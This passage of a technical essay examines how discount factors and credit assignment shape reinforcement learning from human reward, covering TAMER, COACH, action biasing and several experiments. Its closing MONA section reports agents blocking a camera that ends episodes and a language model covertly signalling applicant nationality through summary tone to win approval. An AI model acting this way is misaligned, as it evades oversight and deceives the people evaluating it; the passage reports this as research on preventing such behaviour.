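This makes the improvement at higher values of γ less certain than it looks. Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.43 for the change at γ = 0.9 and about 0.10 at γ = 1. If the later trainers were less able, though, the conversion helped despite that.

A later experiment provides stronger evidence, because Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to the two versions at the same time. They added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was, and gave all agents γ = 0.99. Of the agents that used VI-TAMER, 15 had the continuing version and 16 the episodic one. Far more of the agents with the continuing version reached the goal ten times (p < 0.0001). Knox and Stone also repeated the γ = 0.99 condition in the original continuing maze with 22 new trainers, who did slightly but not significantly better than the first group.

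In the continuing maze, successful agents tended to receive higher ratios of positive to negative reward, whereas in the episodic maze high ratios had been associated with failure. The correlations with success were above 0.595 at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, and positive but not significant at γ = 0.99 and 1. Better behavior probably earned more praise, so we can't conclude that generous trainers teach better.

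Trainers also no longer needed to become harsher as γ rose. Among those whose agents were fully successful, γ had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the ratio of praise to punishment when Knox and Stone left out the γ = 1 group. With that group included, the correlation was −0.32 and significant, so trainers may still have had to hold back praise at γ = 1.

Success rates were similar at all values of γ below 1, so they give the designer little reason to prefer one over another. The case for a high γ is based on how the agents performed after training, when Knox and Stone moved their starting point or blocked their usual path. The conversion worked this well only with a planner that could update every state of the maze many times per step.

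### When the conversion is legitimate

The conversion might seem to misrepresent the task, but an episodic task already contains a jump from the goal to the start. The designer only decides whether reward should count across it. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this explicit by giving every transition between states its own discount factor. The return then becomes

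return = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

where γ₀ is the discount factor of the first transition, γ₁ that of the second, and so on. A single zero removes all the reward that comes after it. In the corridor, we can set every factor to 0.99 except the one for the jump from the goal to the start. If that factor is 0, the task is episodic, and if it is 0.99, the task is continuing. The states, moves and rewards are the same in both cases.

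With values in between, which give what White calls a soft termination, the agent still gives some weight to what comes next. With the mild trainer, the agent prefers finishing to dodging only if the discount factor for the jump is above about 0.88. A small value such as 0.1 would not solve the problem of positive circuits.

White used a factor of 0.1 in a different task, where a simulated taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Turning adds a penalty, which doubles with a passenger on board. With a factor of 0 for the pickup, the taxi took the least penalized route to the passenger and then had to make heavily penalized turns, for a total of −8. With a factor of 0.1, it reached the passenger facing a better direction and finished with −7.7.

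The discount of zero has to apply to the transition, not to a state. When White applied it to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi kept leaving and returning, because each return cut off the future negative reward from the drive. In the corridor, a discount of zero for entering square 1 would likewise cut off all later reward when the agent merely stepped back from square 2.

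MacGlashan and colleagues object that planning ahead on human reward requires a model of the environment and "special treatment of termination conditions". The need for a model is a real drawback, at least for VI-TAMER. The objection about termination is weaker, because in White's formulation the episodic version needs the exception. The continuing version uses the same discount factor everywhere, and the program already has to recognize the goal to restart the task.

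An agent that should learn only from people can also learn from endings, which is a separate reason to hide them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), programs learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from human comparisons of clips. The researchers noticed that ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals something about the task even if the agent sees no reward. In the games, they therefore stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or an episode had ended, although the game still restarted. For the robots, they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

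Once endings are treated as ordinary transitions, the agent may be too willing to fail. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) studied simulated walking robots that lost 10 points and returned to the start whenever they fell or flipped over. On the continuing version of the task, agents trained on that version earned more than agents trained on the episodic version, by choosing actions that brought higher reward but more frequent falls. Raising the penalty reduced falls and sometimes increased the total reward.

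A human trainer's punishment serves as this penalty. If the mild trainer never reacts to the pit beside square 1, an agent that falls in loses only the +1 it could have earned by going forward, which is 1 point out of 100 at γ = 0.99. A loss this small may be acceptable in a simulated maze but not for a robot on a staircase.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy of a continuing task unchanged, but it may make that policy harder to learn. All the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested did poorly when the rewards shared a large constant or when γ was very high. Human praise contains such a constant. Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward per step from every reward, helped. In the continuing corridor, the average for an agent that always goes forward is 1, so centering turns the mild trainer's rewards into 0 and −1.5. These are the optimal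 advantages from the previous section multiplied by 0.75. Wan and colleagues used coded rewards, so their results are only suggestive for human trainers.

The conversion is harder to justify for a task that the agent will perform only once after training. Suppose a careless route takes two steps and earns 1.5 points for each, while a careful route takes four steps and earns 1 point for each. At γ = 0.99, the careful route is worth 3.94 for a single run and the careless one 2.99. If the task repeats forever, the careful route is worth 100 and the careless one 150. A fully myopic agent would also choose the careless route, because its first step earns more points. Before converting such a task, the designer should check that the best way to repeat it is also the best way to do it once.

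A designer who wants to keep the ending can have the program learn what the terminal state is worth. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) does this for programs that imitate an expert. It treats the terminal state like any other state and learns a reward for it from the expert's demonstrations, which show whether the expert tried to reach it. A trainer's key presses don't provide this information by themselves, because the trainer never watches the agent spend time in the terminal state.

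After the conversion, a reward that is the same on every step also stops guiding the agent. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning programs, includes a pair in which the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should continue in the first and stop in the second. If ending the episode led back to the start, both choices would bring the same reward forever, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. A trainer who wants to discourage delay in a continuing task therefore has to reward the step into the goal differently from the others, as the common coded reward does by giving 0 for that step and −1 for every other.

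## Measuring what is lost in planning

An agent that starts in an unfamiliar place, or finds its usual route blocked, can plan a path to the goal only if the trainer's reward indicates which states it should reach.

### A policy or a goal

At γ = 0, Ĥ can convey only a policy, because it ranks the actions in each state without indicating their purpose. Knox and Stone point out that at γ near 1, human reward can convey a policy, the goal of the task or a mixture of both. If a trainer gives +1 for the step into the goal and 0 for everything else, the reward conveys the goal and the agent has to find the route. But if the trainer gives +1 for each step along a chosen route and −1 for any other step, the reward conveys only a policy, even at γ = 0.99. Participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggest that people do train step by step, so a high γ doesn't guarantee that the agent learns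 the goal.

Suppose the corridor has a side passage of four squares that leaves square 1 and rejoins at square 4. The task is continuing. The direct route to the goal takes four steps, and the route through the passage takes six. The agent knows the layout but has never entered the passage, so Ĥ is 0 there. After the trainer has left, an obstacle lands on square 3. If the agent pushes against the obstacle, it stays where it is. The trainer never judged this push, so we set its Ĥ to 0.

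| Reward during training | γ = 0 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for entering the goal, 0 otherwise | gets no guidance on square 1 | takes the passage | takes the passage |
| +1 forward, −1 back | pushes against the obstacle | pushes against the obstacle | takes the passage |
| +1 forward, −0.5 back | pushes against the obstacle | paces between squares 1 and 2 | paces between squares 1 and 2 |

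When the trainer gives praise only at the goal and γ = 0.99, walking laps through the passage is worth 0.99⁵/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 16.3, and staying on squares 1 and 2 is worth 0, so the agent takes a route its trainer never showed it.

The tidy trainer's rewards of +1 and −1 lead to the same choice at γ = 0.99, because pacing between squares 1 and 2 is worth only about 0.5. At γ = 0.7, the praise for entering the goal is too far away to count for much. Laps through the passage are worth about 0.19, while stepping forward to square 2 and staying there is worth 1, so the agent gets stuck on square 2. With this trainer, it finds the passage only if γ is above about 0.88.

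With the mild trainer's rewards of +1 and −0.5, pacing is worth about 25.4 at γ = 0.99, more than taking the passage. This positive circuit did no harm before the obstacle blocked the direct way, because walking laps was then worth 100.

### Unfamiliar cells and a blocked path

Knox and Stone tested the agents from the continuing maze that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps. They started each agent from ten cells off the shortest path and checked whether it reached the goal in fewer than 100 steps. In a separate test with the same limit, an obstacle two cells below the goal blocked the shortest path but left another route open.

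| γ | Agents tested | Reached the goal from all ten cells | Reached the goal with the path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | no count published | no count published | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | no count published | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | no count published | 1 |

Agents trained with a higher γ also reached the goal more often from the ten cells, although Knox and Stone published most of those results only as a chart. For the blocked path, Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.02 for γ = 0.99 against 0.9, and about 0.05 for 0.99 against 1. The poor result at γ = 1 is unsurprising because that value is unsuitable for continuing tasks.

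Knox and Stone conclude that agents trained at higher values of γ learn about the goal itself. The test with the ten cells is weak evidence for this, because an agent can pass it without having learned the goal. If the trainer has praised every step of the usual route, a far-sighted agent that starts somewhere else only has to plan its way back to that route, where the praise resumes. This does require planning, but the agent may still have learned only a policy.

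The blocked path is a better test of whether the agent has learned the goal, and 10 of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 failed it. Their trainers may have taught them little more than a route. Some of the agents may also have found a positive circuit on the near side of the obstacle, as in the corridor with the mild trainer.

Some agents may also have had more experience in the ten cells than others, as Knox and Stone acknowledge. An agent that wandered more during training would have received more feedback in those cells and could have learned what to do there without planning. A cleaner comparison would freeze each reward model and change only γ, as Knox and Stone did with the stored models from mountain car.

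The result for the blocked path depends partly on how the researchers treated the obstacle. They set the predicted reward for the two moves into the blocked cell to 0, because the agent could not know how the trainer would judge them. If the trainer had punished the other directions from a neighboring cell, 0 would still be the highest predicted reward there, and a fully myopic agent would push against the obstacle forever. An agent with γ = 0.99 that has been praised steadily forgoes more predicted future reward by standing still. A trainer might have turned the myopic agent away with a few presses of "bad", but none was present, so the test measures how well agents cope on their own.

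Planning was also unusually easy because the maze had only 30 cells and VI-TAMER knew its layout. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, still judged TAMER to be better at many complex tasks than the best far-sighted methods of the time. Setting γ to 0 does sacrifice planning ability, but the evidence for that ability comes from one small maze.

### What the trainer knows to praise

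The trainer's judgment limits how good a fully myopic agent can become more than the trainer's skill at the task does. Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), notes that people can train an agent without knowing in detail how to perform the task themselves. The Deep TAMER agents that outplayed their trainers at Bowling are an example.

The trainer still has to recognize a good action when the agent takes it. In checkers, a trainer who doesn't see the point of giving up a piece will press "bad", and an agent with γ = 0 will stop making that move even if it wins the game. An agent that adds up reward over time could in principle learn to make the sacrifice, provided that the trainer praises the win enough to outweigh the punishment.

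Knox and Stone call it a "tantalizing prospect" that a far-sighted agent might learn a policy far better than the one its trainer had in mind, but they did not show that this happens. Their tests recorded whether an agent reached the goal, not whether it found a better route than its trainer knew. The trainers had also steered the robot through the maze themselves, so most probably knew a good route already.

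A high γ alone would not be enough for an agent to surpass its trainer, because praise for each step of a familiar route can keep the agent from switching to a better one. Suppose a shortcut opens from square 1 to square 4 of the corridor, so that a lap takes two steps instead of four. With the tidy trainer's rewards and γ = 0.99, the old route is still worth 100, while the shortcut is worth about 50 because nobody has praised the step through it, so the agent keeps to the old route. If the trainer had praised only the step into the goal, the old route would be worth about 25 and the shortcut about 50, and the agent would switch.

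### Letting a coded reward do the planning

For some tasks, a programmer can write a reward that defines success, but an agent learns from it slowly. The designer can then combine that coded reward with human reward and use a different γ for each. The agent learns action values Q from the coded reward alone, with γ at or near 1, and uses Ĥ only when it chooses an action:

chosen action = the action with the highest Q(s, a) + β × Ĥ(s, a)

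Knox and Stone call this action biasing. The weight β sets how much the trainer's opinion counts, and it shrinks over time so that the coded reward eventually determines the agent's actions.

Suppose the mountain car has to swing left to build up speed. Early in learning, its Q is −100 for pushing right and −105 for pushing left, so the wrong action ranks higher. The trainer's model, Ĥ, predicts −0.5 for right and +0.5 for left. With β = 10, Q + βĤ is −105 for right and −100 for left, so the car pushes left. If β shrinks by 2% after each episode, then after 35 episodes Ĥ can no longer reverse a 5-point difference. By then the car has pushed left many times and has had a chance to correct its Q from experience.

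A more obvious method is reward shaping, which adds β × Ĥ to the coded reward and lets the agent learn from the total. In 2011, Knox and colleagues showed that the two methods differ only in the discount factor for human reward. Because a return is a sum, learning from the combined reward amounts to learning two action values and adding them:

Q(s, a) = Q_coded(s, a) + β × Q_human(s, a)

Reward shaping uses the same γ for the coded reward and the human reward. If γ is 0 for the human reward, Q_human(s, a) equals Ĥ(s, a), and the sum of the two parts becomes the score that action biasing uses. The agent therefore plans with the coded reward and uses praise only to evaluate the current action.

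If the episodic corridor uses the common coded reward of −1 per step and 0 for the step into the goal, with γ = 1, a round trip between squares 3 and 4 loses 2 points of coded reward and earns half a point of praise from the mild trainer. With reward shaping, the round trip becomes a positive circuit when β exceeds 4, and the agent never finishes. Action biasing does not include the praise in the return, so the round trip still loses 2 points at any β.

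### Eight methods, then four

In 2010, Knox and Stone compared eight ways of combining the two signals in mountain car. They used two stored reward models, one from the best of the original 19 trainers and one from a trainer in the middle of the group. They combined each model with Sarsa(λ), the standard algorithm from the earlier comparison with TAMER, in at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. Action biasing earned the most coded reward over the whole run with both models. Control sharing came second. In this method, the agent takes the action TAMER rates highest with a certain probability and otherwise follows Sarsa(λ). That probability started at 1 and shrank by 2% after each episode.

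The combinations did more than speed up early learning. When Knox and Stone ran Sarsa(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, it averaged −98.8 or −102.8 points per episode over the last 100, depending on its starting values. The car therefore took roughly 99 or 103 steps per episode. Almost all the combinations that had beaten Sarsa(λ) by the end of 500 episodes also beat these averages.

Sarsa(λ) alone did best when every Q value started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where each step gives a reward of −1. Experience can only lower these starting values, so the actions that Ĥ favors soon have lower Q values than actions the agent has never tried. The combinations mostly worked better when Q started at about −120, because a good action's value then rises when the agent tries it.

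One of the less effective methods gave the agent extra reward for moving to states where Ĥ predicted higher praise for the best action, but this had little influence. Knox and Stone suggest that human reward carries information about which action is better in a state, but hardly any about which states are better. This fits the view that Ĥ expresses a policy rather than a goal. However, the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0 and may have adapted to learners that could not use information about states.

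In the 2011 experiment, two of the researchers trained agents that were already learning from coded reward. They trained for ten episodes of each 500-episode run, starting at the beginning, after 20 episodes or after 60. They recorded 120 sessions and excluded one in which the trainer could not get a reward-shaping agent to the goal. Some of the resulting reward models were seriously flawed, since an agent that followed them greedily would loop forever from certain starting points. The ranges below are average coded reward per episode across the three starting times:

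| Method | Ĥ alone always reaches the goal | Ĥ alone sometimes loops forever |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | −98 to −104 | −99 to −103 |
| Reward shaping | −131 to −141 | −135 to −162 |

With action biasing, the flawed models did almost no harm. Every lap of a loop reduces the total coded reward, so the Q-values of the looping actions should keep falling until they are low enough to outweigh the praise. Action biasing also did better than Sarsa(λ) alone at all three starting times, although the advantage was less certain when training began after 60 episodes.

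Reward shaping helped while the trainer was active, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of training and did not recover for about 100 episodes. Knox and colleagues attribute the delay to the way Sarsa(λ) gradually passes predicted praise from each state to the ones before it. They took the result as further support for choosing actions by immediate praise, but said that a small γ above 0 might help an agent that learns from praise alone.

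Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four most successful methods again and added cart pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep an upright pole balanced. They asked whether each method beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and at its end:

| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Result in the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
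| Action biasing | adds it to Q when choosing an action | met all four criteria in both |
| Control sharing | sometimes lets TAMER choose the action | met all four criteria in both |
| Q augmentation | adds it to Q when choosing and when learning | met all four in cart pole only, and did significantly worse there than the first two methods |
| Reward shaping | adds it to the coded reward | made no significant difference to Sarsa(λ) in cart pole |

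These results are for the best β that Knox and Stone found for each method. Action biasing and control sharing were also the most robust to changes in β, which matters to a designer who can't test many values in advance. In general, methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action and the less they interfered with what the agent learned from coded reward.

A β that only shrinks is unsuitable if the trainer may step in at any time. Knox and Stone therefore made β depend on how recently the trainer had been active in similar situations. Each feature has a trace between 0 and 1 that rises during training when the feature is active and fades when training stops. To get β, the program averages the traces of the features that describe the current situation and multiplies by a constant. In mountain car, the constant for action biasing was 100, so an average trace of 0.9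 in a recently trained region would give a β of 90, and an average of 0.05 elsewhere would give 5.

With this arrangement, both action biasing and control sharing outperformed Sarsa(λ) alone. Even in the least clear-cut case, control sharing in cart pole with training that began after 25 episodes, the agent earned almost twice as much reward. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the researchers did all the training. The stored model for cart pole also came from one of the researchers. The evidence for action biasing is therefore strong for mountain car but weaker for other tasks, although Knox and Stone cite work by Sridharan in which it also sped up learning in a simulated soccer drill.

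Researchers still distinguish between replacing a coded reward and guiding the agent that learns from it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as reward replacement, because predicted human reward replaces the task's own. It classes COACH as guidance, along with policy shaping, which treats feedback as information about the policy. Action biasing fits better with guidance, since the coded reward remains the objective.

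Before relying on action biasing, a designer should check that the coded reward covers everything the trainer cares about, because once β has faded, the agent will pursue that reward even where the trainer would have pressed "bad".

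## Measuring what is lost in credit assignment

When there is no coded reward, a fully myopic agent learns only from the trainer's key presses, and each press applies only to the actions of the last second or so. The agent never works out which much earlier action caused a good result, so the trainer has to do this long-run credit assignment and convey it one step at a time. Knox and colleagues write that the trainer of a TAMER agent must "micromanage" its behavior. They add that far-sighted learners are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design.

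### The work that moves to the trainer

Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe the trainer's signal as a "full judgment on the desirability of behavior", which is why TAMER can skip long-run credit assignment. Confusingly, Knox and Stone call one of TAMER's modules "credit assignment", although it only accounts for the delay in the trainer's feedback. Warnell and colleagues used a window of 0.28 to 4 seconds for Deep TAMER, so even there, feedback cannot be credited to an action more than four seconds old.

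Suppose the trainer in the episodic corridor presses +1 when the agent enters square 5 and otherwise does nothing. The agent then values a step to the right as follows:

| Square | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.729 |

At γ = 0, the agent learns only the last step. Both directions are worth 0 on squares 1 to 3, so it wanders there. If it breaks ties at random, and a step left from square 1 leaves it in place, it takes 13 steps on average to reach the goal instead of 4. More praise at the goal doesn't help. The average number of steps grows roughly with the square of the distance, so in a corridor with the goal 19 steps away, as in the maze, the agent would need 343.

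At γ = 0.9, the agent goes right on every square once it has worked out the three lower values. A planner that knows the corridor can do this almost immediately. A simple trial-and-error learner passes value back only one square per lap, so it needs at least four laps before square 1 has a value.

A trainer can get the same behavior at γ = 0 by praising a step to the right on each of the four squares, which takes four judgments instead of one. Along the maze's shortest route it would take 19, unless the agent can generalize from one cell to another. Each judgment is easy if the trainer knows the way, and the agent can use it immediately. Knox and Stone speculate that giving reward takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating a task. They did not measure whether judging every step is more tiring than judging only the result.

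### Three kinds of feedback in two simulations

How much a short horizon hurts learning depends on what the trainer's feedback means. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers in a 10-by-10 grid. They compared the 2008 version of TAMER with Q-learning and with E-COACH, their corrected version of COACH. E-COACH applies each piece of feedback to every action the agent has taken so far in the episode. Irrelevant actions get credit along with the decisive ones, but that credit should average out over many episodes.

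Each simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward for each step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action agreed with a target policy, or the action's advantage over the agent's current policy. Each learner trained for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

MacGlashan and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison with the original COACH. Their grid was 8 by 5 squares, with the start and the goal at opposite ends of one row. Reaching the goal added 5 points, and entering any square directly between the two subtracted 1 point, so the agent had to learn a detour. They ran each combination 99 times and compared the median number of steps to the goal.

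| Feedback | Shah and colleagues | MacGlashan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | E-COACH and Q-learning did well, TAMER faltered | Q-learning did well, TAMER could fail to learn, COACH did poorly at first setting |
| Agreement with a target policy | all three did well | TAMER did slightly better than COACH, Q-learning failed |
| Advantage over the current policy | E-COACH and Q-learning did well, TAMER had difficulty | COACH did best, Q-learning struggled, TAMER had mixed results |

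TAMER has trouble with task reward because most steps earn nothing, as in the corridor problem. This may matter little in practice because people seldom give one-step task reward, as Shah and colleagues point out. They cite the experiments with cartoon dogs, in which teachers praised intermediate steps.

The results for advantage feedback matter more, because people's feedback partly resembles an advantage. The earlier simulation, which Shah and colleagues cite as a conflicting result, was less favorable to TAMER than they suggest. TAMER's median run did very badly at first and caught up with COACH after about ten episodes, but 29% of the runs timed out in all 100 episodes. TAMER therefore had trouble with advantage feedback in both grids.

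The Q-learning results conflict more sharply. Q-learning learned from the signal of agreement in the larger grid but failed in the smaller one, which MacGlashan and colleagues attribute to positive circuits, loops in which an agent can keep collecting reward. At their γ of 0.99, the nine-step detour to the goal yields a discounted reward of about 12, while alternating between a correct step for +1 and a step back for 0 yields about 50. It is unclear why Q-learning avoided this problem in the larger grid. The outcome depends on γ and on whether the learner discovers such a loop.

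Shah and colleagues expect greedy action selection to work with advantage feedback if TAMER can keep up with the changes, because they consider the action with the highest advantage to be the best one. This is true of the optimal advantage, but the advantage over the current policy only identifies an improvement on that policy, and sometimes fails to identify one.

For example, suppose the only task reward in the corridor is 1 for entering the goal, and the agent always goes left. A step to the right has an advantage of 1 on square 4 but 0 on square 3, because the agent would go left again from square 4. A trainer who reports exact advantages can't praise the step from square 3 until the agent has learned to go right from square 4. Credit then moves back one square each time the policy improves, much as it does in trial-and-error learning.

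This may be why some TAMER runs never improved. COACH is less vulnerable because it initially chooses all actions with equal probability, so a step toward the goal has some chance of leading there. A human trainer would probably praise the step from square 3 anyway, knowing where it could lead, so in this respect people may be better teachers for a fully myopic agent than the simulated trainers were.

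In other respects they are worse, because the simulated trainers judged every step and never tired. At the maze's pace of 800 milliseconds per step, a 1,000-step episode would keep a person busy for more than 13 minutes.

### Five behaviors on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot moved forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that had buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The behaviors involved a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

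| Behavior | Teaching method | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the ball when it is far, back away when it is near | direct feedback | learned | learned |
| Turn away from the ball when it is far, back away when it is near | direct feedback | learned | learned |
| Follow the ball | direct feedback | learned | learned |
| Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | two parts, taught separately | learned | failed |
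| Go to the cylinder | leading the robot there with the ball | learned | failed |

COACH learned each behavior in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer took to check it.

To teach the robot to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it got close, then did the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the two habits should combine into the full behavior. The TAMER robot lost part of the first habit while learning the second, and drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

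For the last behavior, the trainer used lure training, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 at the end, to reinforce everything the robot had done on the way: turning toward the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. Afterward, a robot trained with COACH went to the cylinder without the ball.

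TAMER could not learn this way because it credited only actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before a button press, or about 18 of the robot's decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues expected this failure. COACH used an eligibility trace, a fading record of past actions, and the trainer could choose a short or a long one. The +1 and −1 buttons used the short trace, in which an action lost half its credit in about 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used the long trace, in which an action from ten seconds earlier kept 97% of its credit.

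The long trace lets the trainer praise a whole sequence of actions without specifying which part mattered. It involves no planning. It also reinforces any mistakes the robot made along the way, so the trainer still has to decide when a whole sequence deserves praise.

The study is good evidence of how the two learners can fail, but weaker evidence that COACH is better in general. The only trainer had helped design COACH and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH and causes trouble for TAMER. The TAMER robot also had no button for praising a longer period. A much wider window for +4 might have helped, although the program would then have blended many seconds of driving into its training examples.

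### A late reward and a weak reward

In lure training, the TAMER robot failed because the reward came too late for the robot to credit the actions that had earned it. A different problem caused the robot to forget what it had learned. Positive feedback can lower a prediction if the feedback is weaker than the agent expected, as in the earlier example of the dog's detour.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a strong signal. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward.

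The single press was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying to less than the predicted reward for moving forward. The reward directly followed the action it was meant for, so there was no delay to account for.

A longer horizon would not have prevented this, since VI-TAMER relies on the same kind of reward model. A learner that avoids unteaching can still fail to credit earlier actions for a late reward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely, but without an eligibility trace, the feedback affects only the latest action.

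The simulation in the smaller grid separates the two problems. Without a trace, COACH did poorly with task reward, which mostly comes at the end, but did best with advantage feedback. When MacGlashan and colleagues added a trace that kept 90% of an action's credit at each step, COACH also learned from task reward, though more slowly than Q-learning. Q-learning at γ = 0.99 could pass a late reward back to earlier actions, but it struggled with advantage feedback, whose meaning changed as the policy changed. TAMER had difficulty with both task reward and advantage feedback.

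The comparison is complicated by how the simplified TAMER handles feedback. According to the rule MacGlashan and colleagues give for the simulation, it adds each piece of feedback to a running total. Weak praise can't lower that total, so something other than unlearning caused the failed runs. Old feedback may still have done harm, because it never fades from the total.

The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) attributes TAMER's difficulty with changing feedback to its myopia, which the survey equates with supervised learning. TAMER has both problems, but a designer should distinguish them because they need different fixes. If an agent does something less often after mild praise, the designer should change how it learns from feedback, for example by using COACH or comparing only judgments made close together in time. If praise for a result does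 not change the steps that led to it, the designer can use a longer trace, raise γ or ask the trainer to judge those steps directly.

Raising γ would be the hardest of these fixes on the TurtleBot. At 33 milliseconds per step, a γ of 0.99 gives a reward ten seconds away about 5% of its full weight. To match the long trace, γ would have to be 0.9999. A planner like VI-TAMER would also need a model of how each movement changes the camera image.

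### Who works out the consequences

A trainer who judges each step by its likely consequences has to plan. Critics of training on approval at γ = 0 therefore object that it only moves the planning from the learner to the person who approves. For any approval M(s, a), there is a reward R that would lead a far-sighted learner to the same choices:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M in the next state)

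Suppose a person in the corridor approves of going right with ratings of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on squares 1 to 4, and also rates going left at its long-run value. With γ = 0.9, the formula converts the 0.9 on square 3 into 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The ratings on squares 1 and 2 also become 0, which leaves only the 1 for the last step, the same feedback that the trainer who praised only arrival gave. The person giving approval has already done the multiplication that a learner with γ = 0.9 would have done.

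The objection matters in practice because recognizing a good outcome is often much easier than foreseeing which action will produce it. A person who approves each step has to understand in advance every method the agent is supposed to use. With a far-sighted learner, the person can wait and reward the outcome.

Defenders of approval reply that credit assignment is already solved once the approvals exist. If the designer converted them back into a reward, the learner would have to solve the same problem again, with targets that shift as its estimates change. This is a good reason to use γ = 0 with existing approvals, but it doesn't make them easier to produce.

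A further reply is that mistakes in approval do less damage, because a wrong approval affects the choice in one state, while a wrong reward can create a loop worth seeking out from anywhere. This holds when people exaggerate the difference between good and bad steps, as they tend to do with two keys. A person who gives +1 for right and −1 for left leaves a gap of 2, so small errors do no harm. If approval instead matches the exact values, the gap on square 4 is only 0.19, because going right is worth 1 and going left 0.81. Overrating the step left by more than 0.19 then makes a fully myopic agent turn back every time it reaches that square. An error of the same size does similar damage when the trainer rewards only arrival, since a stray reward of more than 0.19 for the step left makes an agent with γ = 0.9 pace back and forth forever.

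Some designers choose γ = 0 because it moves the planning to a person. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents at γ = 0 on the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They want to prevent agents from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways their designers would reject. If the overseer doesn't see why the first step of such a plan is useful, the agent gets no extra reward for taking it.

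Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world to test how good the overseer's foresight has to be. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, for 1 point. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then got both boxes into the hole. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent did the job as intended. When they added random errors to the approval, it did the job less consistently and had to plan more steps ahead to perform well. Even with large errors, they could find a planning horizon that was long enough for the task but too short for blocking the camera. They had calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task, which a person usually can't do.

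The overseer doesn't need to be able to finish the task to approve an action. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between approving an action because it would help the overseer complete the task and approving it because it will probably be useful to the agent. They usually favor the second, because evaluating a plan is easier than devising and carrying one out. A checkers trainer could then approve a promising sacrifice without knowing every move that should follow.

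An even easier option would be to let the agent continue, look at the outcome and then approve or disapprove of each earlier step. This keeps γ at 0 and means the person doesn't have to predict the outcome, but it can bring back the plans that the method was meant to prevent. In another of their experiments, a language model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, although nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When approval depended on the decision that a second, fixed model then made, the first model learned to get approval by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the second model picked up on.

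### Steps that a trainer cannot judge

A person can't assign credit correctly when the effect of a step is invisible at the time. Suppose a robot kneads bread dough too briefly. The dough looks fine, so the trainer doesn't press anything, or even presses "good". An hour later the robot takes a flat loaf out of the oven, and the trainer presses "bad". Delay credit assigns that press to the second before it, so a fully myopic robot learns that it should not have taken the bread out.

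A far-sighted robot would find this hard too. At one action per second, the kneading lies about 3,600 steps back, and at γ = 0.99 the bad result would have practically no weight at that step. At γ = 0.9999 it would keep about 70% of its weight, but the robot might have to bake many loaves to find out which of its thousands of actions was to blame. The trainer may know immediately, so it would be more efficient to show the trainer a recording of the kneading and ask for a judgment of it. The robot could then learn from the correction with γ still at 0. Unlike the model that summarized loan applications, the robot probably can't influence the trainer's judgment except by baking better bread.

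The trainer may also lack information that the agent has. The TurtleBot's trainer watched the robot but did not see the simplified camera image it used to make decisions. If two situations look different to the trainer but identical to the robot, praise in one and punishment in the other will partly cancel out. A higher γ doesn't help the robot tell them apart. The designer has to show the trainer what the agent perceives, or give the agent better features.

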